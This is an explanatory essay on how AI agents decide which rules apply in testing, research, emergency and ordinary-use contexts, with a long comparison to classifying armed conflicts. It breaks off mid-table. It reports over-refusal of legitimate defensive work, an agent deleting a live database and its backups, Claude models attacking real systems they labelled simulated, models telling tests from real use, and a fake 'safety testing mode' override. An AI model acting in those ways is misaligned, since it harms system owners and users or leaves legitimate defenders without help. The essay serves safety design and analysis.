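# How AI systems should decide which rules apply to the context they are in

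## What it means for an AI system's rules to depend on context

Companies that build and run AI systems give them different rules for different situations. A system may be allowed to attack computers during a security test but not when it answers questions from the public. "Context" here means the kind of situation a system is acting in, and the four main kinds are testing, research, emergencies and ordinary use. Before any of the rules can apply, someone or something has to decide which kind of situation the system is in, a decision called classification. Lawyers have worked on a similar problem for much longer. Soldiers in an armed conflict may use force that police in peacetime may not, so the force allowed depends on whether a situation counts as an armed conflict.

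Take one request to an AI system: break into the server at this address and bring back the customer file.

Suppose a tester built the server for a capture-the-flag exercise, a common kind of security test in which the player must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The customers in the file do not exist, and the tester would learn nothing about what the AI system can do if it refused. The system should go ahead, but break into only the machine the exercise covers.

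Now suppose the server is real and belongs to a bank, which has hired a security firm to look for weaknesses. This is authorised research, and the system should help here too, but only within the scope of the job, meaning the systems, people and actions the job permits. If the bank agreed to an attack on its web server and the system finds a way from there into the payroll, it should report the opening without using it. It probably does not need the whole customer file either, since a single dummy record would show that the weakness exists.

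The decision is harder when an attack is in progress. Suppose intruders are stealing from the user's company, and the user asks the AI system to break into the machine that received a stolen file. The defenders need fast help reading the intruders' code, tracing what they touched and shutting them out, and the system should do nearly all of this work. But it should decline to break into the machine, because it may well belong to another victim and urgency alone gives nobody the right to do so.

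In ordinary use, a stranger types only the request. The system should refuse and perhaps offer to help the person check their own server.

### The parts of the system

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. On its own, it only produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and run in a loop. The model writes out some reasoning, sends a command to a tool, reads the result and repeats. In a set of security tests that the AI company Anthropic reviewed in 2026, single runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work with no human turn. If an agent misjudges its context in the first hour, it can therefore take many actions based on that mistake before anyone sees it.

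The operator is the business, researcher or tester who sets the system up. Operators write its standing instructions, called the "system prompt", which the model reads before anything a user types. The developer's own intentions underlie these instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), for example, describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it in training them. Standing instructions change which answers are sensible. A chatbot for hospital staff can give drug doses that the same model, set up by a shop to handle returns, should leave to a better source.

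Standing instructions also often contain a context label, which is a statement by a developer, operator or user about the system's context, such as "this is a simulation" or "you are assisting an authorised security team". The model reads the same words whether the label is true or false.

Two more parts sit outside the model. A safety filter is a separate program that blocks dangerous requests or actions. Engineers usually call it a classifier, although it sorts requests, not situations. A sandbox is a test environment isolated so that nothing done inside it can reach other machines. That isolation depends on how somebody configured the network, and the standing instructions cannot create it.

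### What a context can change

Context can change what help the system gives, what actions it may take, and which outside safeguards are active. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) illustrates the first two with a pair of requests made at different levels of access.

The first request was for a working attack on a published flaw in React Server Components, a piece of web software, with notes on how to use it. A user with default access got either a warning that the chat looked risky or a refusal from the model GPT-5.5 with an offer of safer help, such as a scanner that checks for vulnerable versions. For a user whom OpenAI had vetted as a defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the attack program and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. The second request was to test the attack on a specific live web address by making the target run a command that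 only prints the name of its operating system. GPT-5.5 declined this even for the vetted user, and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group of users under closer monitoring, wrote a program to attack the address and tried it successfully on a local test service.

OpenAI adds that it trained this first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be significantly more capable. So the last two answers differed far more because of the models' rules than because of their abilities. Yet nothing in the second request showed who owned the address. The user's level of access was used in place of that information, but vetting a person cannot establish that they may attack a particular server. OpenAI acknowledges this gap, saying that wider access will require more confidence about who the user is, which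 machines they are targeting and whether the work is authorized.

Safeguards outside the model can be adjusted separately. Testers who want to measure a model's full capabilities commonly turn its safety filters off, as Anthropic did in the tests mentioned above. Paying customers can get some of the same latitude. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) adjusts the safeguards on its models across three tiers. These range from incident response and malware analysis, through authorised break-in tests, to authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids. Under OpenAI's Daybreak scheme, approved customers see no change until they enable reduced refusals for the specific request. OpenAI states that Daybreak does not authorise activity outside systems the customer owns or has explicit permission to test.

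That last condition is there because it is easy to mistake the absence of an obstacle, such as a filter that has been switched off, for permission. An agent that gets into a server still doesn't know whether the owner agreed to the access, even if the server's defences did nothing to stop it.

### Two ways to get the context wrong

The same structure appears outside computer security. Traffic law forbids a driver to cross a solid line, but the driver may have to cross it to let an emergency vehicle pass. *Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) simulates a self-driving car that faces this choice. Models of this type usually have one fixed ranking of preferred outcomes, but this one has a separate ranking for each context, so that staying in lane ranks highest in one and giving way ranks highest in another. The car cannot observe the legal context directly, so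 it has to infer it from what it can see, such as the road marking, and then act on the matching ranking. Even if every ranking is right, the car will do the wrong thing if it infers the wrong context.

An AI system that misclassifies its context may apply permissive rules, which allow actions forbidden in ordinary use, when it should apply strict ones, or the reverse.

PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, suffered from an error of the first kind. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where engineers try out changes before customers see them and where a deletion does little harm. When the agent ran into an obstacle, it sent one command to the company's hosting provider that deleted the live database and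 all of the backups stored at the same level. The case fits the pattern only loosely, because nobody had labelled the live database as a test copy, and poor access controls were also at fault, since a test task should not have had the means to wipe live data. But it shows one way the error does damage, which is that an agent given the freedom of a test environment can reach systems outside it.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into the opposite error in July 2026. An autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its infrastructure, and the staff wanted language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the staff first tried commercial models, which blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from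 an attacker". The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes as a recently released Chinese model with openly available weights, and ran it on their own machines. The blocks delayed them and forced a change of plan, but they still finished in hours what would usually take days. A company without the hardware or skill to run its own model would have fared worse.

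In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams made to language models while defending live systems in a US competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive or uselessly general answers as refusals. The rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them). The three models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current models refuse.

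The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation ("I'm on the blue team", the defenders' side), against 11.6% of the rest. The claim of authorisation, though true, seems to have counted against the people who made it. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused requests without the claim, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%, which suggests the gap didn't arise only because people mention authorisation more often when a request looks alarming. They also tried to predict refusals, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used the overall meaning of a request scored 0.83, while one that used only alarming words and claims of authorisation scored 0.57. They conclude that the models reacted to how closely a request resembled harmful material. This resemblance is a poor guide to context, since attackers and defenders talk about the same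 things.

Developers accept some of this error on purpose. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response among the harmless uses that the safety filter on its model Claude Fable 5 should allow. But it also gives the filter a "safety margin", which means the filter blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. A wider margin produces fewer permissive errors but more strict ones, so the best width depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A permissive error may delete a database for good, whereas a person who is wrongly refused can often reword the request or find another tool. An agent working alone may have neither option, and Campbell and colleagues warn that it could fail silently, leaving a system exposed while it reports the job complete.

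### Real, authorised and harmful

People who argue about what an AI system should have done often run three questions together. Is the situation real? Is the action authorised? Would it cause harm? An answer to any one of them leaves the other two open. The first two give four combinations:

| | Authorised | Not authorised |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated** | The agent breaks into the target machine of a capture-the-flag exercise. | The agent breaks into a second practice machine that the exercise puts off limits. |
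| **Real** | The agent attacks a bank's web server under an agreement with the bank. | The agent attacks a company that never agreed to anything. |

A system that checks only whether a situation is real will get the top right and bottom left squares wrong. It will refuse the bank's legitimate test, and it will ignore the limits of the exercise because it assumes nothing in the exercise counts. Both mistakes come from overlooking that permission comes from whoever has authority over the machine, and that practice machines have owners too.

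Harm can occur in any of the four squares. The bank may have agreed to an attack that then knocks out its payments at midday. A program written for a simulated target may work just as well on a real one once somebody copies it out of the sandbox. Conversely, the command in OpenAI's second example only prints the name of an operating system, so running it on a stranger's server might do almost no damage, but it would still be a break-in.

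A model can answer one of these questions correctly and still get another wrong. Anthropic reported that during security tests in 2026, one Claude model attacked real systems while describing them as simulated, and another recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was in scope. Better evidence that the target was real could not have corrected the second model, because it had already recognised that.

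### The decisions in order

The designer of such a system first has to separate the rules that may change with context from those that may not. Whether the system helps write an attack program, for example, can reasonably depend on context. But Anthropic prohibits extortion at every tier of its programme, so a system can apply a rule like that without determining the context.

For rules that can change with context, someone has to decide what the context is. This could be the model while it works, the operator who wrote the standing instructions, the developer who vetted the customer, or the owner of the server. Whoever decides needs a threshold, which is the amount of evidence or the facts required before different rules apply. A line in a prompt saying "this is authorised" is one possible threshold, and a signed agreement from the server's owner is a much higher one. Whoever decides also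 needs to check the claims they rely on, because a thief can type the same line as someone authorised to test the server.

Emergencies need their own arrangements because checking takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier within two days and for the tier that covers break-in tests within two weeks. But the intruder at Hugging Face spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

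Testing is the obvious way to check whether a system follows the right rules in each context, but a test is itself one of those contexts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models can often tell a test from real use, so a model that follows the strict rules during a test may not follow them afterwards.

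## How the law of armed conflict decides which rules apply

Two bodies of international law limit what a state may do to people it considers dangerous. Under human rights law, violence is a matter for the police, who may generally kill only to stop an immediate threat to life. When the violence amounts to an armed conflict, the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies as well. It allows a state to kill enemy fighters without warning, detain people without trial and seize cargo at sea, according to the International Law Association's *Final Report on the Meaning of Armed Conflict in International Law* (2010).

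The same classification also brings protections and duties. RULAC's *Classification of armed conflicts*, part of an online project that classifies conflicts around the world, describes several. Each side must let impartial relief supplies reach civilians in need, a duty with no peacetime equivalent. Serious violations become war crimes, for which courts can punish individuals. The rules bind armed groups as well as states, but lawyers still disagree about whether human rights law binds such groups. In a war between states, captured soldiers become prisoners of war, and the captor may not prosecute them for fighting within the rules.

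Human rights law still applies during armed conflict. The International Law Association quotes the International Court of Justice's opinion on nuclear weapons, which held that the right not to be killed arbitrarily continues in war, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. Classifying a situation as an armed conflict therefore changes which killings the right protects a person from, but does not remove the right.

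### The tests

Two articles, common Article 2 and common Article 3, appear word for word in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and determine when the Conventions apply. Common Article 2 covers international armed conflict, meaning armed force between states. This includes declared war, any other armed conflict between states "even if the state of war is not recognized by one of them", and the occupation of another state's territory, whether or not anyone resists. Common Article 3 covers non-international armed conflict, in which at least one side is an armed group. Its text, reproduced in the Lieber Institute's *Conflicts Not of an International Character*, requires each party "as a minimum" to treat humanely anyone who is not fighting, including fighters who have surrendered or been wounded.

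Neither article defines "armed conflict". *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says the omission was deliberate, because a fixed definition would have become outdated and given governments more to argue over. The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation that states have entrusted with promoting this body of law.

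Courts now use a definition of armed conflict from the case of Duško Tadić, whom the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried for crimes committed against civilians in 1992 in the Prijedor region of Bosnia. He argued that the law of armed conflict did not apply because Bosnian Serbs had taken political control of Prijedor without combat. The appeals judges rejected this argument in 1995. They held that states are in an armed conflict as soon as one uses armed force against another. Within a state, the test is "protracted armed violence" between a government and an organised armed group, or between two such groups. The law then applies throughout the territory of the warring states or, in an internal conflict, throughout the territory that a party controls. It was enough that the alleged crimes were closely related to fighting elsewhere.

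The Tadić definition sets two thresholds for armed conflict. Between states, the use of armed force is enough. When an armed group is involved, the violence must be intense enough and the group organised enough, and more of one does not make up for too little of the other.

Courts use indicators to judge whether both conditions are met. In the ICRC's list, signs of organisation include a command structure with disciplinary rules, a headquarters, control of territory, a supply of weapons and recruits, and leaders who can negotiate a ceasefire for the whole group. Signs of intensity include the number and length of the clashes, the kinds of weapons used, how many people were killed or displaced, the extent of the destruction, and whether the United Nations Security Council has become involved. No single indicator is essential, and courts consider all the circumstances.

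Evidence is often missing in a war, so signs of how intense the fighting is may support an inference about how organized a group is, and vice versa. If nobody outside a group knows how its command works, a long series of coordinated attacks suggests that it has one. But both conditions still have to be met. There is no minimum duration, although the ICRC thinks a single use of force is extremely unlikely to be intense enough. The least violent case the International Law Association could find was a thirty-hour battle in Argentina between the army and armed militants, which caused deaths and damage. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights classified it as an armed conflict.

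Coalitions complicate the measurement. Suppose three groups fight the same government, and none fights hard enough on its own to cross the threshold. Fortin (2026), in *If it ain't broke, don't fix it*, explains that under the ICRC's 2025 commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention, the violence of all three may be added together if they coordinate closely enough, for example by planning simultaneous attacks. A shared ideology is not enough. Fortin notes that a trial chamber of the International Criminal Court has taken the same position, but that little earlier precedent supports it.

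### The higher threshold of Additional Protocol II

States added a second treaty on non-international conflicts in 1977, Additional Protocol II, which gives victims more protection than common Article 3 but applies less often. The ICRC derives five conditions from its text:

1. A non-international armed conflict exists under the ordinary test.
2. It takes place in the territory of a state that has joined the Protocol.
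3. That state's own armed forces are fighting dissident forces or another organised armed group.
4. The group is under responsible command, so its leaders can plan operations and impose discipline.
5. The group controls enough territory to carry out "sustained and concerted military operations" and to apply the Protocol.

The last two conditions have a practical purpose, because the Protocol demands more of an armed group than common Article 3 does, and a group without discipline or territory could not meet those demands. The ICRC had hoped that both treaties would cover the same conflicts, but Pejic records that states' concerns about their sovereignty led to a narrower Protocol.

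Nathan Derejko's book *Identifying Non-International Armed Conflict* argues that the two thresholds have since largely merged. Gaggioli's *The Concept of Non-International Armed Conflict* summarises Derejko's argument that responsible command is already part of the organisation that every such conflict requires, that territorial control helps a group to meet the test but is not a separate condition, and that courts use "protracted" violence and "sustained and concerted" operations interchangeably. Gaggioli finds this persuasive, especially on command, since a group that cannot discipline its members cannot obey the law. But the merger is incomplete because, even on Derejko's reading, the Protocol does not cover fighting between two armed groups, however violent, or a state's operations against a group abroad.

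### Does force between states need a minimum intensity?

Lawyers dispute the threshold for an armed conflict between states. The ICRC holds that no particular intensity is necessary, so even a minor skirmish between two armies can start an international armed conflict. It does exclude force used by mistake and force by an individual acting outside their authority. A coast guard that meets resistance when it boards a foreign fishing boat has not necessarily started an armed conflict, and selling weapons to one side does not make the seller a party. Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC's GC IV 2025 Commentary* reports that the ICRC's 2025 commentary keeps this position.

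The argument for a low threshold is practical. RULAC's *International armed conflict* points out that the law has specific rules for the capture of a single soldier. If the law applied only once fighting was heavy, a soldier captured earlier would have no claim to treatment as a prisoner of war.

The International Law Association reached the opposite conclusion after reviewing evidence from 1945 to 2010. It found that armed forces often clash at disputed borders, but states do not classify these clashes as armed conflicts unless they reach a certain intensity. This evidence carries some weight, because customary international law depends partly on what states do and accept as law. But governments also have diplomatic reasons to play down a border clash, so their silence does not show clearly what they think the law requires.

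Much of the disagreement seems to arise because classifying a situation as an armed conflict both protects people and gives states wartime powers. A low threshold extends both, so it appeals to people who want captured soldiers protected and worries people who are concerned about the powers. The Association began its study because the United States had claimed wartime powers against terrorist groups anywhere in the world. Both concerns are reasonable, and no single threshold can fully address both.

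Most experts accept that a cyberattack with physical effects like those of a bomb would start an international armed conflict, but Just Security describes the law as unsettled for attacks that disable systems without damaging anything.

### Facts decide

The drafters of the 1949 Geneva Conventions chose the words "armed conflict" over "war" because, as the ICRC's original commentary observed, a government can always claim that its attack is only a police action or self-defence. Classification therefore depends on what is happening. The ICRC sets aside the parties' motives and legitimacy, and whether the attacking state had a right to attack. According to RULAC, the parties' views may be an indicator but do not determine the answer. For instance, few governments recognised the Taliban as the government of Afghanistan in 2001, but RULAC classifies that year's invasion as an international armed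 conflict because the Taliban ran the country.

Statements by the parties can have legal effect. A formal declaration of war makes the Geneva Conventions apply even if no fighting follows, which protects enemy civilians living in the country that made the declaration. The parties to an internal conflict can also agree to follow more of the rules for international conflicts, as the warring factions in Bosnia did in May 1992. But the Conventions forbid agreements that reduce the protection people have in an international conflict, and a government cannot stop the law from applying by denying that a war exists.

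Consent is also one of the facts that determine the classification, because it changes the relationship between the two states. If one state bombs an armed group inside another state without that state's consent, the ICRC classifies this as an international armed conflict between the two states, even if the bombs hit only the group. If the host state consents, the ICRC does not classify it this way, as long as the attacking state stays within the agreed limits and the host has not withdrawn its consent. RULAC adds that someone with authority to speak for the state must give the consent, without coercion.

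### Who classifies

No central authority decides whether an armed conflict exists, so the parties have to work out for themselves which law governs their operations. They have an interest in the answer, and some governments abuse the freedom to decide it.

The ICRC classifies armed conflicts itself because its work depends on the classification. In a war between states, for example, it has a right to visit prisoners of war. Three of its legal advisers, D'Cunha, Ferraro and de Saint Maurice, wrote in 2024 that staff collect facts, check that they are accurate and complete, and apply the legal criteria to reach a conclusion. The ICRC usually tells the parties its conclusion and makes it public, though it sometimes keeps it confidential. It cannot impose the conclusion on the parties.

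Courts and commissions of inquiry usually classify a conflict later, when they have to decide whether someone broke the law. The ICTY ruled in 1995 on events of 1992. Its judges found that the Security Council had deliberately avoided classifying the Yugoslav wars as a whole. The fighting involved several states and armed groups, so parts of it were international and parts internal. They reasoned that if the Council had called all of it international, some of the gravest crimes under the Conventions would have depended on the victim's nationality. Bosnian Serb forces would have committed these crimes by abusing Bosnian civilians, but the Bosnian government's army would not have committed them by abusing Bosnian Serb civilians, who were its own nationals. The judges called that result absurd. They concluded that the conflicts had both internal and international aspects, so anyone classifying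 a conflict has to specify which parties the classification covers.

### From riot to insurgency

Suppose crowds in a country's capital burn police stations for a week and forty people die. The violence is serious, but no organised group is behind it, so there is no armed conflict. Human rights law and the country's criminal law apply, and the police must try to arrest the rioters.

Some of the rioters then form a militia with a commander, a training camp and a supply of rifles, and it ambushes a patrol every month or two. The militia may now be organised enough for the law of armed conflict to apply, but the fighting is not intense enough, so the government still has to treat its members as criminal suspects.

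The following spring, the militia shells two towns. The army responds with artillery and air strikes, and over three months 60,000 people flee. The violence crosses the threshold at some point in those months, although nobody could name the exact day. Common Article 3 and the customary law of non-international armed conflict now apply. Soldiers may attack the militia's fighters without first trying to arrest them. The militia must treat captured soldiers humanely, and its commanders can face trial for war crimes. Captured militia fighters do not become prisoners of war, and the government may still prosecute them just for taking up arms.

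By autumn the militia has driven the army out of one province and runs its own courts and prisons there. If the country has joined Additional Protocol II, the Protocol's extra protections now apply. If a second militia fights the first, only common Article 3 and customary law govern that fighting.

If a neighbouring state then sends troops at the government's invitation, the conflict remains non-international. The ICRC considers the neighbour a party once it contributes directly to the fighting, even if its own clashes with the militia would not meet the intensity test. If the neighbour instead attacks the government's army, an international armed conflict between the two states begins alongside the internal one. In the ICRC's view, the first exchange of fire is enough to start it. If the neighbour arms and funds the militia and also helps plan its operations, it may have what lawyers call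 overall control of the militia, which would make the militia's war with the government international as well.

### When a conflict ends

Suppose the neighbour withdraws and the militia stops attacking. The law of armed conflict does not stop applying as soon as the violence drops below the level that made it apply. According to D'Cunha and colleagues, deciding that a conflict has ended is more complicated than applying the starting criteria in reverse.

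Under the ICRC's test, an international conflict ends with a general close of military operations, which means the armies have stopped fighting and are no longer regrouping or moving in ways that suggest they will start again. A non-international conflict ends when one of the parties ceases to exist, or when there is a lasting halt in the fighting with no real risk that it will resume. A ceasefire or peace agreement is only an indicator that the conflict has ended. Other indicators are that fighters have disarmed, that the government has disbanded units it created for the war, and that the quiet has lasted. If a conflict ended with every lull and began again when fighting resumed, soldiers and civilians would be unsure which rules applied. Some protections outlast the conflict, so a person still held because of it keeps them until release.

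The last of these tests came under criticism in 2026, when Bradley's *When NIACs end* (NIAC stands for non-international armed conflict) compared it with Derejko's alternative, under which the conflict ends once the armed group can no longer take part in it. Bradley applied both tests to a war in the Central African Republic between the AAKG, an Azande militia, and the UPC, a rebel group. In 2024 the national army absorbed all five of the AAKG's senior commanders and about 500 of its original thousand or more fighters. Direct fighting between the two groups has been in a lull since July of that year.

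Under the ICRC's test, which it repeats in its 2025 commentary, the war continues because the AAKG still exists, the Azande have not received satisfactory reparations for the UPC's atrocities, and AAKG fighters still attack civilians they associate with the UPC. Under Derejko's test, the war has ended because the group lost its commanders, and with them the organisation it needed to fight. Bradley prefers this answer because it treats the conflict as over once one of the two Tadić conditions no longer holds.

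But her own account of the facts makes this a difficult case for Derejko's test. Since April 2025 the AAKG has put most of its strength into fighting the national army and its Russian allies, and its leaders claim more than 5,000 fighters. A group that can do this has probably not lost the ability to fight the UPC. The comparison does show how demanding the ICRC's test is, because a real risk of renewed fighting can last as long as the grievance behind it. While that risk lasts, wartime powers to kill and detain remain available too. Gaggioli says Derejko's approach times each rule separately, which could allow those powers to end before the protections do, but warns that it may prove too flexible and unpredictable.

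### What carries over to AI systems

A context label resembles a government's statement about whether it is at war. The line "this is a simulation" in an agent's standing instructions is evidence about its context, but it should not settle the question when the agent can see that the records it is about to delete belong to real customers. The agent's own description should not settle it either, since a Claude model attacked real systems while calling them simulated. Permission is different because a person with the right authority creates it by giving it. When a bank agrees to a test of its web server, its statement changes the facts, as a host state's consent does. The same limits also apply. The permission must come from someone with authority over the server, it covers only what the bank agreed to, and the bank can withdraw it.

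The developer can also state in advance which facts count, as courts have done for organisation and intensity. For a security agent, these might include whether the target is reachable from the public internet, whether it appears in the written scope of the job, and whether its files name real people. A reviewer could then check how the agent weighed them. Under Tadić, organisation and intensity are separate conditions, so a riot that nobody has organised does not become an armed conflict by growing more violent. This supports having the agent assess whether a target is real separately from whether the agent is authorised to act on it. Indicators still leave room for judgement, since RULAC accepts that different bodies may classify the same facts differently, and two AI systems might also do so.

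Misclassifying a situation does less damage when some rules apply in every situation. Torture and hostage-taking are unlawful in a riot, an insurgency and a war between states, so an officer who mistakes one for another still has no excuse for them. Treaties that ban the stockpiling of chemical and biological weapons also apply in both peace and war. An AI system can also have rules that apply in every context. For example, Anthropic bans extortion at every tier of its cyber programme.

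The law of armed conflict also shows the risk of putting permissions and protections under one label. When the ICRC adds together the violence of a coalition, it binds some groups that would otherwise escape their obligations. But it also makes wartime rules on killing apply sooner, and Fortin is not yet convinced that this is good for civilians. An AI developer can avoid this dilemma by setting separate thresholds for permissions and protections. An agent that has some reason to suspect a database is live should ask before deleting anything, but it should need much better evidence before it attacks a server. There is still good reason to attach duties to permissions, since a state that claims wartime powers has to accept wartime obligations. OpenAI does something similar when it monitors the users of its most permissive cyber model more closely.

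### Where the comparison fails

Relying on facts works in war partly because the facts are hard to fake. A government can lie about casualties, but it cannot easily invent 60,000 refugees. A tester can invent everything an AI agent sees, including the bank, its customers and their emails. Testers often have good reason to do this, because a test that looks artificial reveals little about ordinary behaviour. The agent could then weigh every indicator correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. An attacker could use the same methods to make a real system look like a test.

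An AI agent may also have less time to decide which rules apply than those who classify armed conflicts. Courts can spend years on a classification, and the ICRC can wait for better information before reaching one, whereas the coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's live database in nine seconds.

Developers can sometimes authenticate a context, which armies cannot do because no one can issue a certificate for a war that both sides would have to accept. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it lets a program check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. The owner of a server could sign a statement listing the machines an agent may attack and the dates when it may attack them, and the software that runs the agent could refuse to connect to anything else. But a signature doesn't prove that the statement is correct. If the bank's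 security manager lists a server that belongs to a supplier, the signature will be valid but the attack will still be unauthorised.

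## Sorting the rules: which may change with context and which may not

A developer has to decide which of an AI system's rules can change with context before the system works out which context it is in. Some rules should stay the same in every context. Others forbid actions that do harm in one context and good in another, so the right context may loosen them. Some contexts, such as a conversation with a child, call for extra care and should only tighten the rules. To decide whether a rule can be loosened, a developer can ask whether any context would justify the action it forbids, and how much harm would follow if the system misjudged the context.

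### Rules that stay fixed

A rule should be fixed if breaking it would do very great harm and almost nobody has a legitimate reason to break it. The system can then apply the rule without classifying its context, so an attacker gains nothing by faking the context. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions similarly sets minimum rules that apply in every internal armed conflict.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes an example in which a system message tells the model that it is in a "safety testing mode" and should ignore all safety policies. The user then asks for sexual content involving a minor, and the model should refuse. Only OpenAI can write system messages, so the rule holds even when the company itself supplies the label. OpenAI accepts that safety testers sometimes need "rail free" models, which can produce restricted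 content, but it does not want a message to make its public models behave the same way. Testers therefore get the exception through the choice of model, which OpenAI controls, rather than through a prompt that other people could imitate.

Fixed rules work best as prohibitions, because a system can obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing. The Model Spec tells the model to default to inaction when two of its fixed rules conflict. Fixed duties are riskier. For example, an agent with an unconditional duty to stop cyberattacks might break into a stranger's machine to stop one.

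The wording of a fixed rule may still make it depend on context. The Model Spec always prohibits hacking "unless explicitly authorized". No operator can remove that rule, but applying it requires information about whether the server's owner agreed. The model can apply the ban on giving a precise recipe for methamphetamine just by reading the request, because that ban has no exception for historical or informational questions. Only rules like this one protect against a mistake about context.

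### Rules that context may loosen

Breaking into a server is a crime unless the owner asked for it, as when a bank hires a security firm to test its defenses. A fixed ban would stop the firm as well as thieves, so the rule has to allow break-ins that the owner has permitted.

Permission should lift the ban on hacking only for what the permission covers. Suppose a bank agrees to a two-day test of its web server. The Model Spec recommends recording an agent's scope in a structured form that lists the tools it may use, the latest time it may act and the most it may spend. Here the record would lift the ban for one server and two days. After two days, the agent has to stop until someone confirms a new scope. It must also ask before going beyond the web server, because the Model Spec allows no exception for an out-of-scope action that seems to be in the user's interest.

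### Rules that context may only tighten

Context can tighten rules, as with those OpenAI added for teenagers in December 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) applies them to users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, they build on the safety rules for everyone and require the model to refuse violent or sexualised immersive role play, among other things.

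A sign that is far too weak to justify loosening the rules can be enough to tighten them. Suppose a user asks a model to play the villain in a violent interactive story, then mentions a ninth-grade history test. The model should stop the role play and could offer to help with a milder story. If the user is really a history teacher, they lose an evening's entertainment, but ignoring the hint could do more harm if the user is 14. Adults also have little reason to pose as children to get stricter rules, whereas a teenager has an obvious reason to pose as an adult.

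The same reasoning applies to simulations. The Model Spec tells the model to act as if its actions have real effects "unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if it is probably in a simulation. So a model that merely suspects a database is fake should still treat it as real, and if it suspects that a practice database is real, it should be more careful.

The exception "unless explicitly instructed otherwise" is risky because the person giving the instruction may be wrong. In the security tests that went wrong in 2026, the prompts stated that Claude models had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If somebody has misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies, whereas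 the claim is false and the model has to infer what the prompt's author would have wanted.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic fix and what they leave open

The Model Spec gives every rule a level of authority, which determines who can change it. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation. OpenAI can vary "system" rules between products or for users of different ages, but operators and users cannot change them. Most of the remaining rules are defaults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company has few unchangeable rules because they can limit intellectual freedom, and that it uses defaults so people can predict what a model will do when nobody has stated a preference.

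Some defaults are easier to change than others. A request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to suspend the guideline against swearing, even if the user never mentions swearing. Truthfulness and objectivity are also defaults, but only an explicit instruction can change them. The same distinction would suit permissive rules for agents, since a model can safely infer permission to swear from context but should not infer from a hacker's vocabulary that an attack is authorised.

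Until September 2025, the top level of the Model Spec had the same authority as system messages. OpenAI then renamed it "root" and placed it above them. This made clear which rules no message could change. OpenAI's notes on the latest update, from August 2026, mention no change to the levels.

Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes its first substantial constitution, from 2023, as a list of short, precise rules drawn from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The current one explains the reasons for its instructions. Anthropic argues that models need to understand those reasons to act well in new situations, and that people can apply specific rules badly in situations nobody foresaw. It grants that rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, so it keeps a short list of "hard constraints"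 for the highest stakes. One is that Claude should never give significant help to an attack with biological weapons, even if building one such weapon would prevent many worse ones.

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic also asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing or watching it. Claude is to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard does not apply, and to consider what would be at stake if the situation were real. These requests resemble OpenAI's rule on side effects but leave the model more room to decide.

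Judgement suits cases that nobody could list in advance, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the model got a case wrong. If a rule requires a signed scope before any attack, a reviewer can look for the signature, but when the model may weigh everything it sees, the reviewer has to reconstruct its reasons, which may be mistaken or biased.

Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes. OpenAI tested its models against the whole Model Spec and found 72% compliance for GPT-4o and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover tone and style as well as safety, so they are little help in estimating how often a model breaks a root rule.

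A model can also apply a rule more leniently when it applies many others at the same time. Developers often use one model, called a judge, to grade another's answers. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) gave judges the same scenarios twice, once with a single rule and once with the full set of 57. Depending on the judge, between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules showed a statistically significant change in verdicts, nearly always towards leniency. Many of the largest changes were on style rules, such as being concise, where leniency does little harm, but judges were also more lenient on root rules. A developer who relies on judges should therefore have them check each fixed rule separately.

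### Sorting actions one at a time

Rules can also operate outside the model. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a security layer that intercepts each action an agent attempts, such as a database command or an email, before it takes effect. The layer records what the user asked for and what the agent has done since, and uses that record to sort the action into one of four classes. The table shows how the classes apply to an agent that tries to delete records from a company's database.

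| What the layer finds | Class | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The command would delete the entire live database. | Forbidden | It blocks the command whatever the context. |
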